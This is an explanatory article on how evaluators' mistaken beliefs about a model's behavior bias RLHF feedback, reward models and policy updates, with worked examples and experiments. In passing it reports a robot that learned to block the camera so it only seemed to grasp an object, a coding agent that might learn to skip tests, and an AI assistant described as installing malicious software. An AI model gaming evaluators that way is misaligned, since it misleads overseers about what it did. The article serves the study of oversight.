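# How Evaluators' Mistaken Beliefs About a Model's Behavior Distort Its Training

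## Feedback, training and the evaluator's picture of the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on judgments of their outputs. An evaluator, who may be a person or another AI model, marks some of the system's outputs as good or bad, or picks the better of two. Training then makes outputs like the approved ones more likely. Developers use RLHF for goals they can recognize but cannot write down as a formula, and it has been a standard part of building language models since the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

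Besides their instructions and taste, evaluators bring to this work an idea of what the model usually does, such as how often it invents a citation or whether it checks its own work. That idea is the believed behavior. The actual behavior is what the current version does, and how often, when someone samples it on the relevant tasks. The belief gap is the difference between the two, and it has a definite size only for a named behavior on a named set of tasks. If an evaluator thinks a coding model runs the tests before handing in 90% of its fixes, but the true figure for the tasks in that evaluator's queue is 40%, the gap is 50 percentage points for that behavior on those tasks, though the same evaluator may be right about the model's arithmetic.

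A careful evaluator with mistaken beliefs about a model's behavior can follow every instruction and still push the model in a direction nobody intended.

### From a judgment to a changed model

The loop took its modern form in 2017, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, described training simulated robots and Atari players with three processes running at the same time. In the first, the model acted in its environment while a reinforcement learning algorithm kept changing it to earn higher scores from a second neural network, the reward model. In the second, software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the model's behavior, and a person marked which clip was better, called a tie, or declined to compare them. In the third, training adjusted the reward model's scores to fit the comparisons collected so far. As the model changed,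 it produced new clips for the person to compare.

The reward model fits the comparisons with a simple rule. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards it predicts for two clips, the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The rule accounts for the content of the clips and for occasional slips, which Christiano and colleagues modeled by assuming that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time. It has no term for what the evaluator thinks of the model. If a mistaken belief biases many answers in the same direction, the fitting procedure can only account for the bias by changing the scores, so the reward model learns to reward whatever the belief favored. The bias also spreads beyond the clips the evaluators judged, because they gave feedback on less than 1% of the model's interactions with its environment and the reward model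 scored the rest.

Language models are trained in a similar loop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the situation is a prompt and the action is the whole response. Developers collect either absolute ratings of single outputs, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a thumbs up, or comparisons between outputs, and they usually train on comparisons. Some interfaces let the evaluator say how much better one response is, on a scale of up to eight points, but training often uses only which response the evaluator preferred. The preferred response may be incorrect, since the evaluator only has to judge it better than the alternative shown.

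The comparisons can then train a reward model that guides reinforcement learning, or a direct alignment algorithm can use them to update the model without a reward model. Skipping the reward model does not remove the evaluator's bias, which is in the comparisons themselves. When a program computes the reward, for example by checking a mathematical answer against the key, no evaluator is involved at that step, so the reward does not carry this bias.

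Developers collect feedback and train on it in rounds, because feedback works best on outputs from the model in training or a closely related one. Lambert gives the example of a contract that delivers a batch of human comparisons each week for six weeks, with the buyer hoping to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. An evaluator who holds the same beliefs about the model throughout can therefore be right in the first week and wrong by the last. AI graders now supply part of the feedback too, though the mix of human and AI judgments used to train the latest models is not public.

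### Policy, reward, value and advantage

Four terms from reinforcement learning make it possible to say exactly where a belief about the model enters a judgment. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which a model chooses what to do: it gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The reward $r$ is a number for how good a single step is. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the standard definitions of the other two. The value of a situation is the total reward to expect from it if the model goes on following its policy:

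$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the model first takes action $a$ and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

It measures how much better an action is than what the policy would achieve on average in the same situation.

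*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses a choice between a safe and a risky option to study beliefs about models. A coding agent that receives a bug report can face a choice with the same structure. It can apply a small patch, which earns 0, or rewrite the module. After a rewrite, it still has to connect the rest of the program to the new code, which earns +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it breaks something. Suppose the agent rewrites half the time and connects the new code successfully in 80% of those cases, and that later rewards count in full. The action value of a rewrite is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and that of a patch is 0. The value of the situation is the average of the two, 0.3, so a rewrite has an advantage of +0.3 and a patch has an advantage of −0.3.

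Now let an evaluator hold exactly the right view of what is good, and get one fact about the agent wrong.

| What the evaluator believes | Value | Advantage of rewrite | Advantage of patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: rewrites 50% of the time, finishes 80% of rewrites | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Rewrites 90% of the time, finishes 80% | 0.54 | +0.06 | −0.54 |
| Rewrites 50% of the time, finishes 30% | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 |

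An evaluator who overestimates how often the agent rewrites still ranks the two actions correctly, but sees almost nothing to praise in a rewrite. One who underestimates how well the agent finishes ranks them backwards. This is why the form of the feedback matters. When the evaluator compares two actions in the same situation, the value term is the same for both and cancels, so the first mistake (middle row) does no harm, but the second (last row) still reverses the ranking.

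MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that a trainer who wanted to give feedback equal to the advantage would have to "peer inside" the learner to see its policy, and that in practice the trainer estimates the policy by watching what the learner does.

### Mistakes about an output, about the environment and about the model

The best-known case of misdirected feedback was a mistake about a single output, not a wrong picture of the policy. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that on video it only seemed to be grasping it. The developers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.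 Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, interpret the episode as a false belief about what the robot had done. In their account, the evaluators approved of what they thought was a grasp, and training reinforced holding the hand in front of the object. Giving the evaluators a better view helped correct this mistake, whatever they thought of the robot in general.

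Evaluators can also be wrong about how the environment works. Lambert introduces policies with the example of a thermostat that turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. An evaluator who thinks the room holds its heat for hours would fault the thermostat for switching on at 69°F, even if they had a perfect record of its readings and switches. Dandekar and colleagues cite earlier work on this kind of error. Reddy and colleagues (2018) attributed people's poor demonstrations to their misunderstanding of how the environment responds, and Gong and Zhang (2020) tried to infer both what people want and what they wrongly believe about those responses.

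A belief gap is an evaluator's mistake about the model's policy. The evaluator may see the output perfectly and understand the environment, but still be wrong about how often the model behaves that way or what it would do next.

Mistakes about a single output and mistakes about the policy can cause each other. When part of an output is hidden or takes too long to check, the evaluator has to fill in the missing part, most readily from their opinion of the model. If that opinion is wrong, they can misjudge the output as a result. An evaluator who misreads many outputs will also form a wrong idea of how often the model behaves in particular ways.

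When a judgment depends on what happens later, the environment and the model are hard to separate. In the coding example, the action value depends on both, because a rewrite can fail if the program is fragile or if the agent is careless. If an evaluator marks down the rewrite, we can't tell from the mark alone which of these they had in mind. Dandekar and colleagues observe that even actions the model will choose deterministically can be a risk from the evaluator's side, because the evaluator can influence only the present choice. An auditor can identify the kind of error by asking what information would change the evaluator's mind. The error concerns the environment if the answer is a fact about the program, and it is a belief gap if the answer is the agent's record on past rewrites.

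### Where the picture comes from

Dandekar and colleagues suggest that evaluators may draw on what they have seen of the current policy, on experience with similar systems, or on an estimate of the best such systems can do. They did not separate these sources, but they found that people who had first watched a single video of a self-driving car behaving well gave different comparisons from people who had first watched one of it crashing.

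Evaluators who work through several rounds can form mistaken beliefs about a model from its earlier versions. The rating queue can also mislead even an attentive evaluator. Christiano and colleagues, for example, chose the clip pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most. That is a sensible use of evaluators' time, but no one could work out how the model normally behaves from a selection of doubtful cases. Most evaluators never see a representative sample, meaning unselected outputs from the current model on the tasks that matter, unless someone prepares one for them.

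Marketing and product design set expectations before the first output appears. The closest evidence is an experiment on presentation in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024). Participants delegated 60 math problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI system, and then chose a helper for each type of problem. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% ended up choosing it for every type, including the easy problems on which humans did better. When the same system appeared as an anonymous "black box", 15% did. Smaller cues may also affect expectations. Lambert remarks that users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too quickly.

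Presentation affects evaluators because they judge the model by analogy with people. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expected ChatGPT to fail on the problems that humans find hard, although its performance on that set had no relation to human difficulty. The analogy also leads people to give a few odd outputs great weight. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, they showed parents wrong answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some were understandable misreadings of the question and others were bizarre. Parents' belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the bizarre answers than after the understandable ones. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would be a poor adviser in general, and the parents seem to have reasoned the same way about the chatbot, although the inference does not hold for software of this kind.

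It is unclear how general this is. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a preregistered experiment with 577 people on diagram generation, found that people used the AI less when they saw more errors. However, errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured use rather than stated belief, which may account for some of the difference.

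The behavior of other AI systems also affects how evaluators see a model. Across 13 preregistered studies of AI in public services, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalize an algorithm's failure more broadly than a human's. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work. They thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but did not think worse of humans in general when it was a human.

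The participants in these studies were members of the public reacting to a few examples. Paid evaluators who see hundreds of outputs from one model may well rely less on analogy and rumor and more on the outputs themselves. AI graders' expectations can come only from their training text, their instructions and the outputs in front of them.

### Four routes into feedback, and the order of work

An evaluator's belief about a model can affect feedback in four ways. First, the evaluator may use it as a reference point, judging an output good or bad against how well they think the model performs. In an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, for example, trainers tended to praise or scold a virtual dog for the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before. Second, the evaluator may use the belief to predict what the model will do next, and so prefer the unfinished piece of work that they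 expect this particular model to complete well. Third, they may rely on it to fill in what they did not see or check, for example by assuming that code from a trusted model has been tested. Fourth, they may use it to guide their teaching, choosing corrections, examples or praise according to what they think the learner still gets wrong.

The same mistaken belief can make feedback harsher in one case and more lenient in another. An evaluator who overestimates how often the coding model runs its tests may be unusually harsh when the model plainly skipped them, because the fix falls short of expectations, but unusually lenient when the log does not show whether the tests ran. Knowing that evaluators think too highly of a model is therefore not enough to predict how their feedback will change it.

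Someone who runs or audits feedback collection should first work out how evaluators' mistaken beliefs affect training, which depends mostly on the form of the feedback and how much of the work the evaluators can see. This determines which behavior to measure and on which tasks. The next step is to ask evaluators how often they expect that behavior and compare their answers with how often it occurs in a representative sample. The evaluators should then be calibrated, which means bringing their stated expectations into line with the measured frequencies before they rate, and again when the model changes. Correction in the learning algorithm should come last. It requires a belief model, an explicit mathematical description of what the evaluator thinks the model has done, and a belief model that nobody has checked against real evaluators can introduce another error.

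## Ratings given relative to what the model is thought to do

When evaluators rate answers relative to how they believe a model behaves, two people who agree about how good an answer is will rate it differently if their beliefs about the model differ. Some ways of collecting and using feedback remove this difference before it affects the model, but with others the model learns something false about which answers are good.

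### An experiment with a virtual dog

The best evidence that people rate this way is an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues. Paid workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow goal as fast as possible without crossing any green cells. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of each kind. Bad dogs walked straight through the green cells, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a slider labeled from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to +50, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

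The dogs followed a script regardless of the feedback they got. They behaved as described on the first two walks, and all of them took the detour on the third. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of the third walk, which was the same step in all three groups.

| Dog's record | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

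On average, people praised the step when the dog had been bad and punished the same step when it had not. Earlier studies had found only that people give less feedback as a learner improves, which MacGlashan and colleagues note may be because people get tired. Fatigue would not make one group praise a step that another group punished. Responses still varied a great deal, and the mean feedback for the bad dog is so far below the median that some participants must have punished the step.

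One limit of the experiment is that the participants were right about their dogs, since the label, the examples and the first two walks were all consistent. Belief and actual behavior changed together, so we cannot infer from the results what effect a mistaken belief would have had. To find out, researchers would have to show everyone the same walks under different labels. MacGlashan and colleagues left it to future work to study how people's picture of a learner differs from its actual policy.

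The other limit is that the participants' feedback was only partly relative to what they expected. A dog that always takes the detour is doing no better or worse than usual when it takes it again, so a purely relative judgment would be zero, but participants gave −18.3. They probably also held the dog to the instruction to reach the goal as fast as possible. Purely relative feedback would have been harshest for the good dog's lapse, but its average was slightly milder than the alright dog's, and the difference was not significant. Participants rewarded improvement on a poor record, but there is no sign that they punished a fall from a good record more than continued mediocrity.

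### Feedback as advantage, and an algorithm that unlearns

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. It fits several habits that behavior analysts recommend to animal trainers. Trainers should praise an action less as the learner adopts it, and the action's advantage likewise falls to zero as the learner comes to take it every time. Trainers should also praise a mediocre action while the learner usually does something worse, and criticize it once the learner usually does something better.

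Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback directly as its estimate of the advantage. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters that determine the policy, $\alpha$ for the learning rate, and $f$ for the feedback on action $a$ in situation $s$. The update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the change in the parameters that most increases the probability of the action, so positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for common actions getting feedback more often.

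*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a 2019 extension of COACH, rests on the idea that human feedback is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. That can hold only if evaluators are right, on average, about the policy. Suppose an evaluator knows the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ but has a mistaken estimate $\hat{V}(s)$ of what the model achieves on average. Their feedback is then

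$$f = Q^\pi(s,a) - \hat{V}(s) = A^\pi(s,a) + \left[V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}(s)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the error in the reference point. It is positive when the evaluator expects too little of the model and negative when they expect too much.

An older algorithm, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), treats feedback as independent of the policy. It learns to predict the feedback for each action in each situation and chooses the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues built a scenario where this fails on a real robot. They first rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a pink ball, and the rewards added up to a large score. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once more, it drove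 forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its score for staying until it fell below the score for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

TAMER does not always fail this way. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that it had difficulty with advantage feedback in a simulated grid world, but they note that it did well in MacGlashan and colleagues' own simulations.

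The problem extends beyond TAMER, because training a reward model on absolute ratings relies on the same assumption. The reward model learns one score for each kind of output, regardless of what the evaluator thought of the rated model at the time. If evaluators praise a behavior less once they expect it, their later ratings lower its score even though the behavior is no worse. An evaluator who wrongly believes that the model has already mastered the behavior will give it little praise from the start.

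### When a wrong reference point cancels out

Suppose that answers to a prompt are worth 0, 5 or 10 points, and that a model gives poor, middling and good answers 10%, 80% and 10% of the time, for an average of 5. One evaluator believes that 75% of the model's answers are good, 20% middling and 5% poor, and therefore expects an average of 8.5. Another believes that 5% are good, 20% middling and 75% poor, and expects an average of 1.5. Both know each answer's exact value, and both rate it by subtracting the average they expected from that value.

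| Answer | Worth | How often | Rating if the evaluator expects 5 (correct) | Rating if they expect 8.5 | Rating if they expect 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 10% | −5 | −8.5 | −1.5 |
| Middling | 5 | 80% | 0 | −3.5 | +3.5 |
| Good | 10 | 10% | +5 | +1.5 | +8.5 |

The model's typical answer gets −3.5 from one evaluator and +3.5 from the other. It looks as though the first will train the model out of middling answers and the second will train it to give more of them. However, if training uses the numbers in a COACH-style update, both push the model in the same direction on average. Let $c$ be an error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Its average contribution to the update is

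$$\alpha \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, c \,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = \alpha\, c\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \alpha\, c\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the model cannot make all its answers less likely at once. The update depends on how each rating compares with that evaluator's average rating. The evaluator who expects 8.5 gives an average rating of −3.5. This evaluator rates a good answer 5 points above that average, a middling answer level with it, and a poor answer 5 points below it. The other two evaluators' ratings differ from their own averages by the same amounts.

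This holds on average over many samples, but a mistaken evaluator makes individual updates noisier. In a simple policy with one adjustable score for each kind of answer, either mistaken evaluator in the example raises the total variance of the updates by about 60%, so training needs about 60% more rated answers for the same precision. A developer with many ratings can tolerate the extra noise, but a person training a robot by hand, as MacGlashan and colleagues did in under two minutes per behavior, may stop long before the errors average out.

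The cancellation is exact in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models that generates several answers to each prompt and scores them all. *What Broke & Why* (2026) defines an answer's advantage as its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In its example, four attempts at a math question score 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5 and only the correct attempts get a positive advantage. If four answers are worth 10, 5, 5 and 0, the evaluator who expects 8.5 scores them +1.5, −3.5, −3.5 and −8.5, and the one who expects 1.5 scores them +8.5, +3.5, +3.5 and −1.5. Subtracting the average turns both sets into +5, 0, 0 and −5, and their standard deviations are equal, so the advantages are the same. *CoRPO* (2025) explains that the group's average estimates the current policy's expected reward. The algorithm therefore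 computes its reference point from the group's scores, and the evaluator's expectation doesn't affect the result.

Comparing two answers to the same prompt also removes the error, as in the earlier coding example, since $(10 - 8.5) - (5 - 8.5)$ and $(10 - 1.5) - (5 - 1.5)$ both equal 5. However, it does not correct a mistake about what the model will do next.

In tasks with many steps, the learning algorithm must also account for the discount factor $\gamma$. COACH credits each piece of feedback to earlier actions as well as the latest one, so that good results can reinforce the decisions that led to them. Shah and colleagues showed that COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores $\gamma$ and so overvalues distant rewards. They proved that a corrected version, E-COACH, converges whether the feedback is the reward for a single step, a judgment of right or wrong, or the advantage.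 The proof for advantage feedback relies on later advantages averaging zero whatever the model did earlier, so crediting them to an earlier action introduces no bias.

When evaluators rate each step relative to what they expect of the model, mistaken expectations can change which actions training favors. Suppose an evaluator's low expectations add one point to the rating of every step. Before discounting, an action that leads to twelve more steps then gets twelve undeserved points, while one that leads to five more steps gets five. The error cancels if all attempts have the same length. Otherwise, low expectations favor long attempts and high expectations favor short ones. With high expectations, for example, a coding agent might learn to hand in its fix without running the tests.

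### When it does not cancel

A thumbs up or down records only whether the answer beat the evaluator's expectations. An evaluator with high expectations gives middling and poor answers alike a thumbs down, while one with low expectations gives middling and good answers alike a thumbs up. No later calculation can recover the lost distinction from either evaluator's ratings.

The harm depends on what the model currently produces. Low expectations do the most harm once the model is fairly good. Training then removes the poor answers but doesn't favor good answers over middling ones, which start out eight times as common in the example. High expectations do the most harm on hard prompts. If two of four attempts are poor and two are middling, all four get a thumbs down. Each score then equals the group's average, so GRPO makes no change, although the model could have learned to avoid the poor answers.

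Correct beliefs would not solve this. An evaluator who rightly expects 5 has no clear reason to accept or reject a middling answer, and will start rejecting middling answers as the model improves. A numerical scale that is too short can cause a milder version of the problem. On a scale from −5 to +5, the evaluator who expects 8.5 would have to give poor answers −5 instead of −8.5, which shrinks the difference between the ratings of poor and middling answers from 5 points to 1.5.

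Pooling scores from several evaluators causes a different problem. A good answer gets +1.5 from the evaluator who expects 8.5, and a middling answer gets +3.5 from the one who expects 1.5, so ranking by score puts the middling answer first. If each answer goes to one of these two evaluators at random, the middling answer will outrank the good one in a quarter of such pairs.

A reward model trained on many such scores can still recover the right order, because random assignment turns the evaluators' errors into noise. Assignment that depends on an answer's content is riskier. If the evaluators with low expectations receive most of the long answers, for example, the reward model can learn to reward length.

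A single evaluator's reference point can also move. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analyzed data from 50 people who had rated agents continuously, for five or ten minutes per task, while the agents learned three simple games. Stretches of behavior that looked nearly identical received very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen attribute this to people rewarding exploration at first and expecting purposeful play later. They did not measure expectations, so lapses of attention may account for some of the inconsistency.

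To correct for this, they turned the scores into comparisons between moments at most five seconds apart, assuming that an evaluator's standard hardly changes in that time. They counted differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties. With ratings from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, reward models trained on these comparisons produced better agents in all three games than those trained on the raw scores. With ratings from all 50 people, the method did slightly worse than raw scores in one game. Using comparisons helps correct for changes in an evaluator's standard, but not for careless ratings.

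Ji and Chen also found that, in the two more complex games, training a separate reward model for each evaluator and averaging the models' predictions for each pair worked better than training one reward model on everyone's data. This may be because the evaluators had different reference points, though people also differ in taste and care.

Shifting standards can look like progress. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, a 2025 study of research ideas, collected human ratings in two waves. Between the waves, the researchers tuned an AI grader to the first wave's ratings. AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave than in the first, but the score of a human-written idea that appeared unchanged in both waves rose by 0.44 points. After correcting for that rise, the researchers found no lasting improvement. The drift may have had nothing to do with beliefs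 about AI, but without the repeated idea the researchers would have mistaken it for an improvement in the system.

### High expectations can also raise ratings

In the 0/5/10 example, higher expectations always mean lower ratings. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in two experiments with a total sample of 1,260. Introductory statements raised or lowered expectations before people and language models judged suggestions of equal quality. Both judged the suggestions more favorably when they expected more. The relatively mild feedback for the good dog's lapse might reflect the same effect, though that difference could easily be chance.

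Both effects appear in an experiment in which people used a model for some time. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people to one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Each person first saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. The page described their assigned model for a third of the people, a stronger model from the same family for another third, and a weaker one for the rest. They then used their assigned model to reproduce an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

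Before using the model, people whose model was oversold rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for those whose model was undersold. They also rated its intelligence higher, at 5.46 out of 7 compared with 4.79. After the tasks, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised its own, which is consistent with people judging a model against what they were led to expect. The gap between the groups narrowed but did not disappear.

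Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. Each coefficient below is the change, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that predictor.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work produced | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
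| Gain in the person's confidence in working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The two coefficients for quality were not statistically significant, and the other four were. The quality coefficients may be too low, because GPT-5 graded the work, its grades correlated at only about 0.3 with human evaluators' average grades, and errors in a predictor usually shrink its coefficient. The grades still picked up real differences between models, since stronger models led to better work (a coefficient of 0.44), while the landing page had no significant effect on quality. Another reason for caution is that people who say a model exceeded their expectations are likely to raise their opinion of it whatever caused the good experience.

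Morabito and colleagues' experiment did not test their conclusion that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as models. Participants gave an overall impression of one model rather than rating individual answers or comparing pairs of them, and nobody trained a model on their ratings. A comparison between two answers would cancel the effect of any expectation that applied equally to both. The finding is more relevant to the thumbs up and down that people give inside a product, where a new advertising campaign might change the share of approvals while the model stays the same.

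### Choosing a feedback format

High expectations can raise or lower ratings, so choosing a format in which their effects cancel is safer than correcting for an assumed direction. The best default is to compare two answers to the same prompt, as long as both come from the current model and the same evaluator judges them together. If the answers come from different models, the evaluator may expect more from one than the other, so the interface should hide which model wrote which answer.

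Comparing two answers cannot show whether either is good enough to use. When a project needs to know that, or when the training method needs scores, one evaluator should score all the answers to a given prompt, on a scale wide enough that scores rarely reach either end. GRPO can then remove that evaluator's constant error, because it subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If different people score answers in the same group, the differences between their errors remain.

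When many evaluators give scores, the records should include who gave each score and when. If prompts are assigned to evaluators at random, it is reasonable to subtract each evaluator's average score before pooling. Otherwise the subtraction can do harm, because an evaluator who received the hardest prompts will have a low average even without being a strict scorer. Repeating a few fixed outputs in the queue every week will show whether evaluators' standards are changing.

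Instructions need the most care when evaluators give a thumbs up or down. Evaluators asked "Is this a good answer?" can easily read it as "Is this a good answer for this model?" A criterion such as "the user could run this code without changing it" refers only to the answer. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) cite evidence that instructions can change the kind of feedback people give, and warn that learning can depend critically on whether the feedback is of the kind the algorithm assumes. An auditor can test a criterion by giving two groups of evaluators the same outputs with different descriptions of the model. If the share of approvals differs between the groups, the evaluators are still rating the answers relative to what they expect from the model.

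## Preferences that depend on what the model is expected to do next

When an evaluator compares two answers to the same prompt, their opinion of how good the model usually is cancels out, but a mistaken belief about how it would continue from each answer does not. This matters most for unfinished work, such as the opening steps of a long coding task, a plan, or one turn of a conversation. To choose between two unfinished answers, the evaluator has to predict how each will turn out, which depends on who finishes the work.

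Most preference training of language models avoids the problem by treating a complete response as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the competing accounts of how people form preferences are then nearly equivalent. The accounts differ when developers collect comparisons on an agent's partial runs or on separate steps of a model's reasoning.

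### Three accounts of a comparison

Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be two stretches of behavior, called segments, each a series of situations $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. All three accounts give each segment a score $S$ and turn the difference into a probability by the rule that Christiano and colleagues used, here with a factor $\alpha$ added:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,[S(\sigma_1) - S(\sigma_2)]}}$$

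The larger $\alpha$ is, the more reliably the evaluator picks the segment with the higher score. The accounts differ only in the score.

| Account | Score of a segment | What the evaluator judges |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ | What happened during the segment |
| Regret | $\sum_t \gamma^t A^{*}(s_t,a_t)$ | How good each action is if perfect play follows |
| Belief-based | $\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)$ | How good each action is if the model goes on as the evaluator imagines |

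Here $A^{*}$ is the advantage under the best possible policy. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so the score is the negative of the regret. $\pi_b$ is the policy the evaluator imagines.

Christiano and colleagues' reward model relies on summed reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed using regret instead. They gave the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but hasn't touched anything yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape and loses some reward. The car about to crash has the higher summed reward, but most people would prefer the one that escaped, as a model based on regret predicts.

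To see which account fits real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. They then measured how well each account predicted comparisons that were not used to fit it. The prediction error was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for a coin flip. These errors correspond to a typical probability of about 57% for people's actual choices under regret and about 54% under summed reward, which is a modest improvement. When Knox and colleagues trained reward functions on the data, regret led to near-optimal play more often with small sets of comparisons, while both accounts led to near-optimal play with large sets.

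The experiment shows that people consider what would happen after a clip ends, but it can't show whose driving they imagine. The participants had just driven the van themselves, so they may have imagined a perfect driver, their own driving, or whatever they thought the van would do. Judging by regret also requires evaluators to recognize the best behavior when they see it, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely where people lack expertise.

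Dandekar and colleagues replaced the perfect policy with the imagined one. If the environment has no randomness, the belief-based score of a segment of $T$ steps simplifies to

$$\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T V^{\pi_b}(s_T) - V^{\pi_b}(s_0)$$

When both segments start in the same situation, the last term cancels. The evaluator's belief then affects the comparison only through $V^{\pi_b}(s_T)$, how well they expect the model to do after the segment ends.

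Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score segments in nearly the same way, by adding the evaluator's estimate of future reward to the reward so far. In their example of what goes wrong when training ignores that estimate, an evaluator wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. The evaluator wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure, and therefore prefers a move to the left. If the learning algorithm uses the true map and assumes the evaluator knows it too, it can fit the preference only by assigning a large reward to the left edge, which the evaluator never wanted the robot to reach for its own sake.

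### A safe choice and a risky one

The coding agent described earlier earns 0 for a patch, +1 for a rewrite that breaks nothing, and −1 for a rewrite that breaks something. Suppose this version of the agent breaks something after 60% of its rewrites, but the evaluator thinks the figure is 20%. The evaluator compares a run that stops just after the patch with one that stops just after the rewrite. The table gives the chance of preferring the rewrite when $\alpha = 1$ and later rewards count in full.

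| What the evaluator goes by | Worth of patch | Worth of rewrite | Chance of preferring the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Perfect play from here on | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Belief that 20% of rewrites fail | 0 | +0.6 | 65% |
| True failure rate of 60% | 0 | −0.2 | 45% |

With enough comparisons from this evaluator, training teaches the agent to rewrite every time, which loses an average of 0.2 per bug report. The opposite mistake is worse. If rewrites really failed 20% of the time and the evaluator believed they failed 60% of the time, the agent would learn to patch every time and miss out on an average of 0.6 per report.

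The size of the belief gap is a poor predictor of the damage. The preferred action switches between patch and rewrite at a failure rate of 50%. An evaluator who believes the rate is 5% when it is actually 45% is wrong by 40 percentage points, as in the example, but still prefers the right action. An evaluator who believes it is 45% when it is actually 55% is wrong by only 10 points but prefers the wrong action. An auditor with limited time should measure the behaviors whose true frequency is near such a threshold, since small mistakes there can change the labels.

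### How much a wrong belief can cost

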